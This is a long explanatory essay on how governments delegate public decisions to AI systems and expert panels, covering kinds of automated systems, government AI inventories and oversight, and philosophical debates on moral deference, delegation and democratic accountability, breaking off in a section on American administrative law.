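# Understanding and Reviewing Policy Decisions Delegated to AI Systems

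## How AI systems take part in public decisions

A public decision is a choice that a government body makes under legal authority and that binds or benefits other people, such as whether a claimant gets unemployment benefit, whether a visitor gets a visa, or how much fine dust a city's air may contain. Officials have long used computers for parts of this work. The Canadian federal government has had AI systems since 1994, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Some software in government offices only sorts documents, some gives an official a score or a draft answer, and some issues the decision itself.

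Automated decision-making is the usual name for a process in which software produces a decision, or a score or recommendation that largely settles it. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, prefer this term to "artificial intelligence" because it covers every system to which a public body has delegated a decision in whole or in part, whatever technology the system uses. Here, delegating a decision means giving another person, body or system the task of making it, within terms that the delegator sets. The technology a system uses still greatly affects what anyone can later find out about how a decision was made.

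### What a person can read from the system

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by what officials, auditors and citizens can do with them. If the only concern is what a person can read from the system, the five classes reduce to three: written rules, statistical models that learn from past cases, and language models.

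In a rule-based system, a programmer turns a statute or policy manual into code, such as an instruction to refuse any household whose income is above a certain sum. Several US states run their benefit programmes on such systems, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. Anyone with the code and enough time can trace a refusal to the line that produced it. This is a real advantage but a limited one, because a person can't keep thousands of intersecting rules in mind, and reading a rule doesn't show how it will affect the people in the database. For example, Rystrøm and colleagues describe a seemingly neutral rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which can exclude women who took maternity leave.

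In a statistical model, a program derives the rule from earlier cases and their outcomes, rather than a person writing it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that gives each factor a weight and adds up the weighted factors. An auditor can read the weights to see which factors raise a score. Other statistical models, such as deep neural networks, are too complex for even an expert to read this way, so the auditor has to run test cases and examine the outputs. Even when the weights are readable, they show only how factors were associated with outcomes in past cases, not whether a factor should count against a family.

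Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn to predict text from a large, general body of writing. An outside company usually trains the model, and the agency then adapts it with instructions in ordinary language but cannot fully inspect its training data or design. A language model can write out reasons for its output on request, which makes it look easier to understand than other AI systems. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees these reasons reflect the actual basis of the output. Fluent answers can also be wrong. For example, New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. An agent is a language model that developers have connected to databases and other tools so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself. Estonia is upgrading its public-service assistant, Bürokratt, in this direction. Reviewers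 of an agent have to check its chain of actions as well as its answer.

### How much the system decides

None of this determines how much power the system has. A crude written rule can refuse claims without human review, while a very capable language model may only summarise a file. Some researchers therefore sort systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgment. Rystrøm and colleagues object that this is too coarse if used alone, since a "suggestion" may be one number or several paragraphs of prose. The objection seems right, so it is sensible to ask of any system both what a person can read from it and how far its output determines the decision.

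Delegation to an AI system has three degrees. The system may advise while an official decides, decide unless an official objects, or decide alone.

In a hypothetical claim under the six-month rule, a woman applies for a benefit, and the agency's records show eight months without work. Seven of those months were maternity leave. The law in this example requires the agency to ignore maternity leave, but its database records it as unemployment. Her claim should succeed, because a letter from her employer, attached to the application, proves that she was on leave.

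If the system advises, a caseworker sees "refuse: unemployed for more than six months" on her screen. She still has to open the file, write a decision and sign it before anything happens to the claimant. If she reads the employer's letter, she will spot the system's mistake.

In some arrangements, an AI system's decision takes effect unless an official objects. For example, the system enters a refusal and schedules the letter for Friday. A caseworker receives a list of the week's pending decisions and can stop any of them, but if she is ill or busy, or checks only every twentieth case, the letter can go out without review. Some US state platforms have worked in roughly this way, with caseworkers reviewing a sample of outputs before the agency made them final.

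If the system decides alone, the letter goes out overnight. The person who handles the appeal is the first with authority to read what the employer wrote, so nobody reads it if the claimant assumes the computer is right and doesn't appeal.

The mistake is the same each time, but the system's role affects when a person could catch it and who has to act. If the system only advises, an official has to step in before the woman loses her money, whereas under full automation she has to act to get it back. The type of technology would affect what the caseworker or appeal officer finds in the file. A written rule leaves a line of code that somebody can look up, a statistical model leaves a score and perhaps some weights, and a language model might leave a polite paragraph about insufficient recent employment.

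An AI system's actual role can differ from its official one. If a caseworker has two minutes per file and accepts nearly every recommendation, a system officially described as an adviser is closer to making the decisions itself. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) accounts for this in memorandum M-25-21 (2025), which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Agencies must consider a system's risks whether the AI "merely informs" a decision, partially automates it or fully automates it.

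Australia has examples of both AI-assisted and automatic decisions. Services Australia, the agency that pays most benefits, promises in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that a human makes the final decision where AI assists. But in August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, reported on automatic decisions that had cancelled people's income support without considering their circumstances. The cause appears to be that the system had not been changed to match a change in the law, according to the heading of the International Ombudsman Institute's notice about the report.

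### One case, or the rule for every case

The decision on the woman's claim is a case decision, which applies a policy to one person, whereas a policy decision sets the terms for everyone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent American policy decision, the revision of the national air quality standard for PM2.5, or fine airborne particles. Changing that one number took three years, during which the government reviewed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. A wrong policy decision can hurt millions of people rather than one household, which is one reason governments usually publish and consult on policy decisions.

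Software blurs the line between policy decisions and case decisions. A programmer who codes the six-month limit, with or without an exception for maternity leave, settles the matter for every future claimant without a comment period. Scholars of bureaucracy say that discretion moves from the official at the counter to the people who design the system. Something similar happens when an agency sets the risk score above which it will investigate a family, or installs a new version of a model. Caputo argues that some of these updates amount to amending the rule the system applies, and that the law should treat them that way. So an agency that believes it has automated only case decisions has probably made some policy decisions in the process. Agencies can also use language models to draft the text of a rule, which is openly a policy task.

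### How much of this governments already do

The United States publishes the fullest official count of government AI uses. Its 2025 federal inventory, updated in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as "high-impact" (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445. The Office of Management and Budget defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that using AI to decide applications for federal benefits is high-impact.

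The larger figure covers projects at every stage, and about 9% of the entries describe systems that agencies have already retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number of uses that agencies have deployed or piloted at 1,818, about half the total.

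It is also unclear how fast the total is growing. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% from a 2024 count of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, and its percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from a change in reporting, with no major change in actual use.

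The 445 high-impact uses matter more for checking decisions, and that count may well be too low. Agencies decided that a further 110 uses, which OMB's rules presume to be high-impact, were not. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" of the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that she found this definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, said that it would be much easier to tell whether a system is part of the decision process at all. Their criticism is strong because whenever a system's formal role is to advise, an agency can say that the official was the basis of the decision. Even among the deployed uses that agencies do accept as high-impact, Brookings found that the public records for more than 85% lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

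Canada published its first register in November 2025, listing over 400 AI systems from 42 institutions, some of them still early research. A ministerial briefing, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), describes the purposes of a few: clearing backlogs of recalculated unemployment insurance claims, flagging possible abuse of the old-age pension, and speeding up routine, low-risk applications for work permits. In the United Kingdom, central government must publish a record of the algorithmic tools it uses. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, and the total has since reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page on the OECD's AI site. Such registers can leave out many systems. In 2024 the Dutch court of audit found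 that only 5% of the AI systems that public bodies had reported to it were in the public register, according to Mark and Morison.

All these counts have two limits. They give the number of systems, but one system may handle a dozen decisions a year or several million. Government counts of "AI" can also leave out systems that follow plain written rules, which OMB's definition excludes. A federal benefits platform that ran entirely on hand-written code could refuse claims without human involvement and never appear among the 3,611. Such counts may miss a lot of automation at agencies like Services Australia, which says it does not use AI to process claims but does automate payments. The agency handled 468.5 million claims in 2023–24, according to its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025).

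### Who normally checks a public decision

Even before agencies used AI, a citizen could ask several kinds of overseer to review a wrong decision. A superior official within the agency can reopen the file and ask the caseworker why she decided as she did. There may also be a tribunal outside the agency, which hears the claimant and can often decide the claim afresh. A court on judicial review considers only whether the decision was lawful, reasoned and fairly made. For high-impact AI, OMB tells agencies to give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate".

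Auditors and ombudsmen can examine many cases at once and find errors that no single claimant could see. The Australian report on cancelled payments is one example. Another is a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress. GAO examined an earlier round of AI inventories and told fifteen agencies to correct theirs.

Legislatures change the law and question ministers. In January 2026 a British parliamentarian asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government and what human oversight applied to them. The minister answered four weeks later, and Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reproduces the answer. Reporters find things that officials would rather not disclose. FedScoop, for example, pointed out that the US health department had declared few high-impact uses for an agency with its mission. Voters can remove a government,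 but an election is a poor way to fix a faulty benefits system, and voters depend on someone else to notice the fault first.

Most of these overseers know less about the subject than the agency does. Caputo describes how American law has dealt with this since the railway age. It requires agencies to keep a record, give reasons and disclose information, so that judges and legislators can check the work even if they couldn't do it themselves. These tools depend on the record being worth reading and on the stated reasons having influenced the result. An agency can also refuse to disclose the information. Mark and Morison report that the French family benefits agency at first declined to release the code of its welfare-scoring system because that would "give fraudsters the keys". The Dutch government kept secret the indicators in SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud, until a court struck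 the system down in 2020, partly for its opacity.

Overseers need different things, though. A tribunal that hears the woman's claim from the beginning needs only her employer's letter, and the kind of machine that refused her makes little difference. A supervisor who wants to ask the decider why it refused her is in a much worse position. Lawyers and engineers call a decision "reviewable" if someone with authority to correct it can reconstruct it, test it against a standard and change it. Which of the ordinary checks still make this possible when the decider is an AI system?

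## Deferring to an expert and delegating to an expert body

Governments were relying on judgments they could not fully check long before they used software. A health minister might defer to an epidemiologist on how a virus spreads, or delegate the decision about who gets the first vaccines to a panel of doctors and ethicists. Both are commonly called leaving it to the experts, but some philosophers distinguish them because only deferring, which means taking someone's word for an answer, seems to rule out understanding that answer.

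Deferring to an expert means accepting a judgment because the expert made it, rather than because one understands the reasons for it. In *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Matheson (2017) writes that one person defers to another about a claim when she comes to believe it merely because she discovers that the other person believes it. Understanding a decision means grasping why it is right or wrong well enough to judge a similar case oneself.

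Delegation distributes work and need not involve any belief about the answer. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, a paper about choices in which every option has a moral cost, gives the example of someone who can save only one of two apparently equal patients and flips a coin to choose. Nobody who does this takes the result as evidence of which patient should live. A government that appoints an expert body (a panel, commission or agency with the knowledge and authority to advise or decide) hopes for a better decision than a coin toss would give, but it too can hand over a question without forming a view on the answer.

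### The argument about panels

Gopal Sreenivasan, a philosopher at Duke University, uses this distinction to defend a common practice in *Deference and delegation* (2020), whose abstract appears on PhilArchive. Governments often put ethicists on policy panels, while many philosophers think there is something wrong with taking a moral view on someone else's word. Sreenivasan argues that the philosophers' complaint, whatever its force against individuals, does not reach the panels. Set out in steps, with the fourth supplied to complete it, his argument is as follows:

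1. A person who defers to an expert does not understand why the expert is right.
2. A person who delegates a policy question can still understand why the experts answered it correctly or incorrectly.
3. As a matter of administrative logic, nobody can require officials who delegate to understand whether the experts answered correctly.
4. What makes moral deference objectionable is that the person who defers lacks understanding.
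5. So no similar objection applies when officials delegate a policy question to a panel that includes moral experts.

Suppose a ministry asks a panel to rank groups for a scarce vaccine, and the panel puts care-home residents ahead of teachers. An official can read the report, follow the reasoning about who is most likely to die, and agree with it. She can also notice that the panel misread its own figures. In both cases, she understands the reasoning even though the ministry delegated the ranking to the panel. If she believed that care-home residents should come first only because the panel said so, she would be deferring to the panel and wouldn't understand why they should come first.

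The claim about administrative logic probably rests on the fact that a ministry appoints a panel because its own staff lack the time or knowledge to answer a question. If officials had to verify the panel's answer, they would have to redo its work, and the ministry would gain nothing by delegating.

This gives Sreenivasan two possible defences of the ministry. One is that delegation takes nothing away from the official, since she remains free to understand the panel's decisions. The other is that an official who never understands them has broken no duty, since nobody could have expected her to. The defences are awkward to combine, because both would also cover a ministry where nobody understood any of the panel's decisions. It is hard to see why someone who worries about moral deference should be content with that ministry. Whether they should be depends on what is wrong with moral deference.

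### Why moral deference seems wrong

Most people happily defer on matters of fact. Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* uses the example of arctic foxes in Kamchatka. I can believe that they live there on your word alone, and nobody will find this strange. But something seems to be missing if your word is my only reason for believing that hunting them to extinction is wrong.

The debate is about what philosophers call pure moral deference. Worsnip explains in *Deference to Experts* that this is deference on the moral questions that remain once all the facts are settled. Asking a vet whether foxes feel pain doesn't count, even if the answer changes one's view of hunting.

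Alison Hills argued in 2009 that ordinary adults have strong reasons not to take moral claims on someone else's word, even an expert's. Knutzen describes her as the best-known pessimist about moral deference. Hills thinks the person who defers misses out on moral understanding, and that an action lacks moral worth if the person doing it doesn't understand why it is right. But she allows that in some situations a person probably has most reason to defer.

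The philosopher Sarah McGrath sees a puzzle for anyone who believes in objective moral truths. If some moral facts are deep and unobvious, some people are presumably better than others at finding them. In a 2011 passage quoted in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, she writes that moral deference should then seem "no more peculiar than deference about scientific matters or geography". Yet it does seem peculiar. She has also pointed out that anyone can compare two weather forecasters by checking whether it rained, but there is no similar way to check two ethicists' past verdicts.

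Defenders of moral deference answer that getting moral questions right matters more than working them out alone. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, appeals to a duty to minimise one's risk of doing wrong. If I have good reason to think that you are more likely to be right than I am, but follow my own judgment anyway, I put other people's interests at risk for the sake of my independence.

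Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, goes further and denies that there is anything to excuse. In his main example, the narrator's poor cousin asks to stay for a few days while interviewing for a job. The narrator's flat is tiny. He could put his cousin on the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or find a friend with a spare couch, and he does not know whether generosity requires paying for the hotel. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity, and she tells him that paying would be excessive and the friend's couch is fine. He accepts this because Gina is reliable, although he still does not understand why she is right.

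Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better if the narrator understood. But suppose the narrator can't, however hard he tries. He can then defer, guess or do nothing. None of these will give him understanding, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to guess or do nothing rather than defer.

Sreenivasan grants that a person who defers to Gina may be at fault if he could have worked the answer out himself and didn't bother. But the fault lies in the decision not to think, and it would be just as bad if he had guessed instead of asking her. Sreenivasan concludes that even this case gives no objection to deference as such.

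This seems a good defence of the narrator, who has no control over whether he can follow Gina's reasons. It applies less well to a government, which decides what a panel must provide along with its answer. If a ministry asks only for a ranking and later defends itself by saying it had no way to understand the panel's reasons, it created that situation itself. Sreenivasan's later argument about delegation does not depend on the Gina case, and someone who objects to moral deference in individuals could still accept it, though they would want to know what the ministry had asked the panel to provide.

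### Arguments too complex for a politician

Politicians who consult moral experts can weigh an expert's argument and act on it only if they find it sound, or they can follow the conclusion because an expert reached it. In *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, Elster (2023) asks whether politicians can always rely on weighing the argument.

He starts from what he calls the standard view of experts in politics, in which experts supply facts and politicians supply values. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, scientists could estimate how far closing schools would slow the virus and how much it would harm children's mental health. Politicians had to decide whether the benefit was worth the harm. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, has suggested that moral experts can fit into this arrangement as long as politicians treat their advice as input and make up their own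 minds.

Elster replies that some moral arguments are too complex for politicians to assess. He notes that moral philosophy has become specialised and that its arguments often rest on technical concepts. The political philosopher Christopher Bertram cites the decision theory behind John Rawls's account of justice and the bargaining theory behind David Gauthier's. A good writer can simplify some of this for a government report, but Elster claims that some complexity must remain for the argument to be sound.

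A politician who meets such an argument faces a dilemma. She consulted the expert because she thought the expert was more likely to be right than she was. She defers if she follows the advice, but if she ignores it because she can't assess it, she lowers her chance of making the right decision.

Elster rejects the solution of having experts give only conditional advice, of the form "if these are your values, this policy follows", because a set of values rarely settles a policy. For example, a government may want to save lives and treat people fairly but not have decided whether a 30-year-old's life should count for more than an 80-year-old's because the younger person has more years left. Whoever decides this makes a moral choice, and a politician who can't follow the reasoning won't notice that choice.

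Elster prefers a different answer, which draws on public reason, the requirement that governments justify their policies with reasons that citizens can share. He takes this to mean, in part, that the reasons must be accessible. An argument that only specialists can follow fails this test even if it is correct. Moral experts should therefore not offer it as policy advice, and politicians never have to defer to it.

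I think this is the most useful proposal in the debate for anyone designing a panel. However, a government that excludes complex arguments will sometimes reject a sound one and choose a worse policy, and people may be hurt as a result. Elster's answer also covers only the moral part of an expert's case. He accepts that politicians must usually take nuclear engineers and climate scientists on trust. But the moral and factual parts are often mixed. A statistical model that ranks patients by the years of life a vaccine would save includes a moral judgment about how to choose between the 30-year-old and the 80-year-old, and a minister may mistake that judgment for epidemiology.

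Worsnip describes the corresponding mistake by experts, which is to make judgments outside their field. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this "epistemic trespassing". An epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads has no special knowledge of how to balance infections against the disruption of children's schooling. A minister who can't tell which of these questions is epidemiological will defer to her on both.

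### Deference as a preference about who decides

Some philosophers use "defer" in a sense that doesn't contrast with delegation. *Deference and Delegation*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, starts from the idea that you should defer to someone when you would prefer them to make decisions for you. Kevin Dorst and his co-authors treat this idea mathematically in *Deference Done Better*.

A choice problem, in this account, is a set of options whose value depends on facts that the chooser is unsure of. You defer to an expert if, for every choice problem, you expect to do at least as well by letting her choose as by choosing yourself:

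**E(value of the expert's choice) ≥ E(value of *a*), for every option *a* in every choice problem**

E stands for expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their likelihood. You calculate both sides with your own probabilities, before you learn what the expert would choose. A weaker, local version covers only certain questions. For example, you might let a doctor decide about your medicines but not your savings.

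Suppose you have to answer 100 yes-or-no questions of equal importance. On average, you would answer 60% correctly and an expert would answer 90% correctly. Delegating all the questions to the expert would therefore get you 30 more right answers on average.

Unless you know something more about a particular question, you should follow the expert even when you feel sure she is wrong. If she is right on 90 of 100 questions and you are right on 60, and your errors are independent of hers, you will both be right on 54 questions and both wrong on 4. She alone will be right on 36, and you alone on 6. So you will disagree on 42 questions, and she will be right on 36 of them, or about 86%. Your own opinion is still useful for deciding when to ask for her reasons, since 6 of her 10 mistakes are among those 42 disagreements.

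At the end you have 90 right answers but don't know why any of them is right. If the expert retires and a 101st question arrives, your chance of answering it correctly is still 60%, because deferring hasn't made you better at judging similar cases.

The figures also depend on knowing how accurate the expert is. Worsnip describes a dilemma about how to define an expert. Experts defined by public status are easy to find but not always reliable, while identifying experts by their record of being right takes some of the knowledge that the non-expert lacks. A weather service can publish its hit rate, and a vaccine panel can perhaps show that its predictions of deaths were accurate, but no later event will show whether the panel was right to vaccinate care-home residents before teachers.

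Greater accuracy isn't enough to justify delegating to an expert, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose 60 of 100 benefit claimants are eligible, and wrongly refusing someone is ten times as bad as wrongly paying someone. An official who grants every claim is right 60 times and wrongly pays 40 people. If each wrong payment counts as 1 unit of harm, the total is 40. An expert who wrongly refuses ten eligible people and gets everyone else right is correct 90 times, but her mistakes do 100 units of harm, so the official should not delegate to her.

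This expert fails the formal condition because she treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The mathematics describes what would happen if the expert applied her knowledge to *your* view of what matters. A real panel applies its own view, so a ministry that wants it to apply a different one has to write that view into the terms of the delegation.

The formal account and Sreenivasan's distinction therefore address different questions. The formal account is about whom to trust with a decision, and a person can fully satisfy it without understanding anything. It gives officials a good reason to delegate, but someone who asks why a particular claimant lost her benefit learns from it only that the expert is usually right.

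### A patient, a ministry and a minister

The distinction between deferring and delegating is clear enough in the abstract. It becomes less tidy in ordinary cases.

A patient believes that a blood-pressure drug is best for her because her doctor recommended it. She is deferring to the doctor, but she still decides whether to take the drug. A month later, before an operation, she tells the surgeon to do whatever seems best if he finds something unexpected, and he removes her appendix while she is under anaesthetic. She delegated that decision to him and had no belief about it when he made it, though she can ask him afterwards why he did it. The phrase "following the doctor" is too imprecise to distinguish these two relations.

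Sreenivasan's argument best fits a ministry that appoints a vaccine panel. *Malleable Morality*, a paper on health policymaking, reports that governments frequently sought moral experts' advice on vaccine priority and intensive-care triage during the pandemic. If a ministry gives the panel power to set the ranking, it is delegating, and its officials need no opinion on where teachers and care homes should rank.

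Delegation can also produce a decision when experts disagree too widely for deference to help. The philosopher Michael Huemer advises ordinary people to suspend judgment in such cases, since if the experts can't settle a question, probably nobody else can. But a ministry with doses in the freezer can't suspend judgment for long, because the doses expire. A panel can vote to produce a ranking, even if the evidence gives nobody good reason to believe that it is the best one.

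A panel may also be preferable to a single adviser. *Should You Defer to Individual Experts?* (2025, listed on PhilPeople) argues that one should generally not believe a claim on one expert's word, because experts tend to speak about complex questions, and complexity makes people less reliable. More experts help to the extent that they judge independently. As Worsnip notes, a second expert who merely repeats the first one's view adds no evidence.

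Many real panels only advise, however. The Norwegian government created an Expert Group in Ethics and Priority Setting to advise it on which groups should get the coronavirus vaccine first. A minister still has to decide what to do with such a panel's recommendation, and she can weigh its arguments or follow it on trust.

A minister might sign whatever such a panel sends her. She has delegated nothing in law, since the decision is hers, but in practice the panel decides. She defers to the panel if she believes that each ranking is right because the panel produced it. But she may have no belief about the ranking, and sign because she has forty other papers to deal with or because her department expects it. *Deferring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls signing because it is expected deferring to authority, as opposed to deferring because someone knows better.

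This minister's case shows that an organisation chart doesn't show who understands a decision. She has full legal power, but she makes no real choice and may never learn the reasons. An official in the delegating ministry has no power over the ranking, but might have read the report carefully and be able to defend every line.

An official can relate to an AI system's output in any of these ways. Suppose a system recommends refusing a claim. A caseworker who checks the file to see whether the claimant's circumstances support a refusal is treating the output as advice. If she accepts the refusal because the system is usually right, she is deferring to it, as officials who accept machine output unchecked often do. If the agency lets the system send refusals overnight, it has delegated the decision, and the caseworker may have no belief about the claim. When a system gives her only a risk score,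 she can take it more or less seriously, but she has no argument to assess.

### How anyone comes to understand

Both halves of Sreenivasan's contrast are open to doubt. He holds that deference excludes understanding, but people often accept something on trust and understand it later. Knutzen discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a student adopts a moral conclusion on a professor's authority without following the argument. In one version, the student goes home, thinks hard about the question and comes to see the reasons himself. In another, he never thinks about it further, and years later he still believes the conclusion only because the professor said so. Knutzen finds the second case much more troubling, and most readers will probably agree.

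He thinks that continuing to hold a moral belief on trust is more of a problem than forming it that way. He adds that people should defer at the outset only when the matter is urgent, and that nobody has to reflect on everything, because reflection takes time that they might better spend on other morally important goals. *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that inquiring for oneself doesn't really conflict with deferring on what one can't find out alone.

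Sreenivasan could reply that the first student stopped deferring once he saw the reasons, so deference and understanding never coexisted. This is right, but it makes deference exclude understanding by definition, and it narrows the difference between deference and delegation. Neither the deferring student nor the delegating ministry needs to understand the reasons on the day of the decision, and both can learn them later. A ministry that adopts a panel's ranking in an emergency is like the student in the lecture hall. If it still can't explain the ranking three years later, when the emergency is over and the same policy determines who gets the next vaccine, it is like the student who never thought about the matter again.

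The other doubt is that Sreenivasan shows only that delegation is compatible with understanding, not that a given ministry has that understanding. This compatibility is enough to reject the idea that delegating a moral question is always wrong. But if moral deference troubles us because people act on moral views whose reasons they can't see, then a ministry that never reads its panel's reports should trouble us too.

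His point about administrative logic applies to individual officials, since it would be absurd to require every official to verify every answer. It doesn't follow that the whole institution may remain ignorant. A government can require some people to understand some of the answers, such as a small team that studies a sample of decisions and reports to the minister.

The claim that no similar objection applies to panels is also too broad, because lack of understanding is only one objection to moral deference. Elster worries that such deference gives experts more influence over policy than other citizens have. Han van Wietmarschen, as Worsnip reports, similarly argues that some political deference conflicts with citizens' equal opportunity to influence political decisions. Appointing a panel does not by itself remove these worries, which belong to a wider debate about what Lafont (2020), in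 *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls "blind deference".

Ministry officials can understand what the panel decided only if its ranking comes with reasons they can follow. Elster's accessibility requirement helps the panel identify whom to write for. A clear and honest report could still go unread, so the ministry also has to give someone the job of reading it, with enough time to check the reasons and enough training to notice a mistake.

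Even an official who has read the report may only have memorised the ranking. A good test is to ask her about a group the panel didn't consider, such as carers who live in the care homes where they work. If she understands that the panel weighed each group's risk of dying against its risk of infecting vulnerable people, she can say roughly where these carers belong and why. Otherwise, she will have to go back to the panel. A ministry could put a few such cases to its officials before the panel rules on them, then compare the officials' answers and reasons with the panel's.

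## How expert bodies answer to citizens and courts

An official who can place the live-in carers correctly has understood the panel's ranking, but the official's understanding is little comfort to a teacher who has to wait four more months for her vaccine. She didn't choose the panel and may never read its report, but she is bound by its ranking. Political philosophers disagree about whether a democracy may bind her in this way. Lawyers have spent more than a century developing ways for people like her, or judges on their behalf, to check experts' decisions.

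### Three kinds of blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to institutions that expect citizens to defer blindly to other people's political decisions. She accepts delegation and doesn't want citizens to vote on everything. Critics of her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* interpreted "blind" differently, so she later distinguished three senses of the word.

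Deference is *politically* blind if a citizen has no reason to expect the decisions to match those she would make herself if she had the relevant information and had thought about the question. Lafont's example is a voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin. Deference is *reflectively* blind if the citizen has no reason at all to trust this person or body, and *informationally* blind if she knows nothing about the issue.

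Suppose two neighbours live under the American limit on fine dust in the air (PM2.5), and both defer to the regulator. One has asthma and has never heard of PM2.5. If she has good reason to think that the regulator puts health first, as she would, her deference is blind only in the informational sense. The other owns a small foundry, has read the studies and respects the regulator's scientists. He is better informed, but his deference is politically blind because he has no idea how the regulator will treat the loss of a few hundred jobs.

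Lafont objects only to political blindness. A citizen can keep some control over decisions she knows nothing about if she has some reason to expect them to go the way she would want. In Lafont's view, free consent doesn't remove political blindness. People who authorised a dictator to decide everything would not be living in a democracy merely because they could withdraw the authorisation later.

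The political theorist Robert Goodin replied that this leaves out most of what people do. At one extreme, everyone endorses every law, which happens in no real country. At the other, people obey someone just because she says so. A passenger on a sinking ship falls between these extremes. He follows the captain's orders partly because they are the captain's, but also because an orderly evacuation saves lives and somebody has to coordinate it. Goodin thinks deference stops being blind once it rests on a person's own critical judgment about whom to follow. He also notes that Lafont herself settles for less than full endorsement. She asks for institutions through which citizens can contest a law and demand reasons for it, and hopes they will find the result reasonable enough not to resist.

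Lafont answers that she criticised one end of the scale and never had to defend the other. This seems fair, and it narrows the dispute to people who defer because they think someone else is more likely to be *right*. Suppose a citizen accepts majority decisions because she believes majorities usually find the correct answer. Goodin holds that she has used her judgment and is not deferring blindly, but Lafont holds that she still is, in the political sense, because the correct answer might go against everything she values.

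Goodin asks what happens if a citizen values correctness most. Lafont replies that nobody can adopt a decision as her own without knowing the reasons for it, because the reasons determine what else she has to accept. A government might permit gene editing of embryos because it is harmless, or because the benefits to many people outweigh the risks to a few. Someone who accepts the second reason also accepts a view about sacrificing a few people for many, which affects what she should think about quite different policies. If she knows only that the decision is probably correct, she can't tell which view she has accepted.

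This dispute matters for expert bodies because the usual argument for them is that they are more likely to be right. Goodin's position is convincing on how many people a given level of dust will kill, since a sensible citizen wants the correct number whatever her politics. Lafont's is more convincing on where to set the limit, which depends on how much risk is acceptable and at what price. Evidence that an agency is accurate gives the foundry owner a reason to trust its estimates of deaths, but he still can't tell from that evidence what the agency will do with them.

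### Why knowledge is not a right to rule

A citizen who fully trusts the experts might still ask what entitles them to give her orders. In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Daniel Viehoff rejects the idea that knowing better gives anyone a right to rule. David Estlund had earlier made a similar point by imagining a reply to the expert: you may well be correct, but what makes you the boss? A structural engineer who finds a weakness in someone's roof gives the owner an excellent reason to repair it, but she doesn't gain the power to rebuild it at his expense.

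A reasonable argument for deferring to experts draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate, roughly, if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its orders than by relying on their own judgment. Experts often meet this test. But the test is easiest to apply to one person at a time, and a limit on fine dust binds both a woman with asthma and a foundry owner, who want different things from it. Someone has to decide whose concerns count, and by how much, before an expert can serve either of them.

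In a democracy, an expert body's right to decide policy is supposed to come from the elected legislators who gave it the task. It may decide only within the terms they set, and someone has to be able to tell whether it has kept to those terms.

In *Public Deliberation and the Fact of Expertise* (2017), the Norwegian social scientists Cathrine Holst and Anders Molander ask how people who know less than experts can hold them to account. They propose mechanisms that act on how experts behave, what they conclude, and the conditions in which they work, without expecting laypeople to follow an epidemiologist's model.

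A rule on behaviour might require the vaccine panel's members to declare any payments from vaccine makers. The ministry could test the panel's conclusions by sending the draft ranking to outside epidemiologists and ethicists, and then to a parliamentary committee that asks why care homes come before schools. The working conditions include who is on the panel. If all its members trained in the same discipline, they may all make the same mistake without noticing, so the ministry might add an economist or a nurse.

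These mechanisms mostly reduce reflective blindness, by giving the teacher a reason to trust the panel without reading its report. They do less to reduce political blindness, since an honest, diverse and carefully reviewed panel may still value things she does not. A parliamentary hearing comes closest to helping with that, because politicians can ask about values as well as evidence.

### What American law asks of an agency

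American administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers, has developed especially elaborate versions of these checks. Caputo traces them to the railways. In 1871 a locomotive ran into a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, killing 29 passengers, and an investigation found that the company had broken no existing law. Judges were also unprepared for disputes over freight charges, because they had no way to work out what a "just and reasonable" rate was. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, a body of specialists, to deal with such matters.

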